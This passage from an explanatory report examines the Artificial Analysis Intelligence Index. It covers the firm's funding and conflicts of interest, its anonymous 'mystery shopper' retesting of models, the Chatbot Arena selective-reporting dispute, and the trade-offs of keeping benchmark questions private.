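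The founders, Cameron and Micah Hill-Smith, described their business in a January 2026 podcast, Latent Space's *Artificial Analysis* (2026). They began it as a side project in 2023, and it had grown to just over 20 people. The public website is free. Businesses pay for a subscription to reports on questions such as whether to lease chips or pay another company to run a model. Artificial Analysis also designs or runs private benchmarks for paying customers, some of which are AI developers.

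Hill-Smith said that nobody pays to appear on the website, and Cameron said that nobody can pay for better results. The host, Shawn Wang, had an interest in the company, which lists him among its backers. He asked whether the company pays developers' normal prices when it tests their models. The answer in the transcript is "there is a mix", so developers may cover some of the cost of evaluating their own models.

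That cost has risen sharply. The founders recalled initially spending hundreds of dollars on all their testing. By October, running Fable 5.1 at max effort cost $13.04 per index task, according to Artificial Analysis. The company repeats many tests to reduce noise, which multiplies the cost.

The founders also described a safeguard they call the "mystery shopper" policy. A developer may give Artificial Analysis private access to a model, often the only way to test it before release, but the developer could supply a better model than the one it sells. Artificial Analysis therefore repeats its tests anonymously, using accounts that aren't tied to its own web domain. It tells developers about this in advance, and Hill-Smith said that none had objected, because each wants to be sure its competitors aren't cheating.

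The policy works best at catching large differences. Two runs of the same model can differ by more than an index point by chance, so a developer that secretly supplied a slightly better model might escape notice. The policy also does not address the main complaint about September, which was about the choice of tests and their release date.

### Possible conflicts of interest

Artificial Analysis ranks companies that may also be its customers. Even if customers can't buy better scores, Artificial Analysis could hesitate to publish a result that would offend an important customer. This risk would be greatest if a few large developers supplied most of its revenue. Private benchmarking might also help a developer find its model's weaknesses before launch, which would give it an advantage over developers that don't pay.

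The company also has good reasons not to favour any developer. The developers compete with each other, so if it favoured one, it could lose the trust of the rest. Its subscribers pay for advice on which models to buy, and that advice would be worth little if developers could influence it.

Its investors are another possible source of conflict. Besides Wang, the company's backers include Nat Friedman, Daniel Gross, Andrew Ng and Adam D'Angelo, who have all had close ties to companies that Artificial Analysis tests. D'Angelo joined OpenAI's board in 2018, Ng joined Amazon's in 2024, and Friedman and Gross went to work for Meta in 2025. These ties do not show that any of them influenced the index, and their interests would not all favor the same company.

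Outside companies also supply some of the tests. In version 4.3, Surge AI's GDP.pdf and the test based on Zapier's AutomationBench made up 15% of the index. In version 5, those two and Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0 made up 25%. Cognition sells an AI coding agent, so it buys models from some AI developers and competes with them. FrontierCode makes up 15% of version 5, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46% on it to Astra's 42%. That difference added 0.6 points to Opus 5.5's lead, which was only one point overall. Astra's equally large advantage on Terminal-Bench-Science offset it.

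A supplier that knows the private questions could misuse them by training its own model on similar tasks or selling such tasks to a developer. Artificial Analysis could reduce this risk by requiring suppliers to disclose which ranked companies they do business with. Limiting the weight of each supplier's test would also help, but when the leaders are a point apart, almost any test can decide the ranking.

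OpenAI's connection to the tests is through GDPval-AA, which uses OpenAI's tasks. Astra was not helped by the test's origin, but it did benefit when Artificial Analysis cut the test's weight in September. Someone looking for favouritism could object either to keeping the test or to cutting its weight.

The company's announcements, Cameron's interview and the Hacker News criticism contain no evidence that OpenAI influenced the September revisions. Cameron said that Artificial Analysis takes feedback from AI companies and its many users but does not adapt its tests to any one company or model. Outsiders could check this if Artificial Analysis published the feedback that led to a revision.

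### The Chatbot Arena dispute

Chatbot Arena, another well-known AI ranking, faced a more specific accusation in 2025. It shows users two anonymous answers to the same question and ranks models by the users' votes. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reportedly uses Arena ratings, rather than the Intelligence Index, to compare models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) reported that a few large developers could test many unreleased models on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before it launched Llama 4. The paper also estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data from users' votes, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models were ranked there.

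Publishing only the best result is misleading even if every version is equally good. If a developer tests 27 such versions and the scores contain random noise, the highest score will be about two standard deviations too high on average. A developer that tests only one version doesn't get this advantage.

Arena replied that it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024 and that every developer was welcome to submit more models. It argued that the ranking was not unfair just because one developer chose to submit more models than another. It also saw no point in publishing scores for models the public could not use.

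At Chatbot Arena, model developers chose which of their own results to publish, and the public could not see the rest. In September, Artificial Analysis changed the tests for every model and published the new tests and weights, so critics could start examining them the same day. In both cases, someone could choose after seeing the scores. Disclosing every private test would address the problem at Arena, but Artificial Analysis would need to set the Intelligence Index's revision date and tests in advance.

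A problem like Arena's could also occur at Artificial Analysis, since it tests models before release, though luck would matter less. A 95% margin of one index point implies a standard deviation of about half a point, so the highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would gain about one point from luck on average. Testing the released model again, as the mystery shopper policy provides, would remove that gain, but not the advantage of choosing a version that really is better at the index's tests and no better at other work.

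### The cost of keeping tests private

The AfterQuery dispute shows why Artificial Analysis wants private tests. Both of the index tests that AfterQuery advertised had public questions, so a data seller could study them and produce similar ones. Private questions can also be exposed, because Artificial Analysis usually has to send them to the developer's servers to test a model, and the developer could record them. Anonymous accounts make the test harder for the developer to recognise.

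But private tests also make mistakes harder to find. AA-LCR is public, so anyone could have found its faulty answer keys by checking the documents. In October the company also revised ambiguous and erroneous questions in AA-Omniscience. Outsiders had little chance of finding those problems because most of that test is private, and they still cannot check most of the corrections.

This would matter a lot in a competition like South Korea's. When Motif asked why it had lost, the ministry could publish its score on every part of the evaluation. If a team lost its place because of a private test, it could see its score but not the questions it got wrong. It would have to trust Artificial Analysis, which sells benchmarking to AI developers and created two of the private tests, worth 30% of the index.

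One partial solution is to publish a sample. For AA-Omniscience, the company released public questions chosen to give results consistent with those from the private set. Outsiders can run a model on the sample and compare its score with the official one. A large difference could mean that the scoring is flawed or that a developer trained on the public questions. Outsiders cannot use this method to find an error in a particular private question, and AA-Briefcase has only one public example, far too few for a comparison.

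Independent reviewers could check the rest under a confidentiality agreement. They could examine the questions, answer keys and a sample of the judges' verdicts, then publish their findings without revealing the tasks. Some secrecy is useful because the index helps decide who gets public money, which makes the rewards for gaming it large. But with 60% of the index private, outside review would be more useful than making even more of it private.
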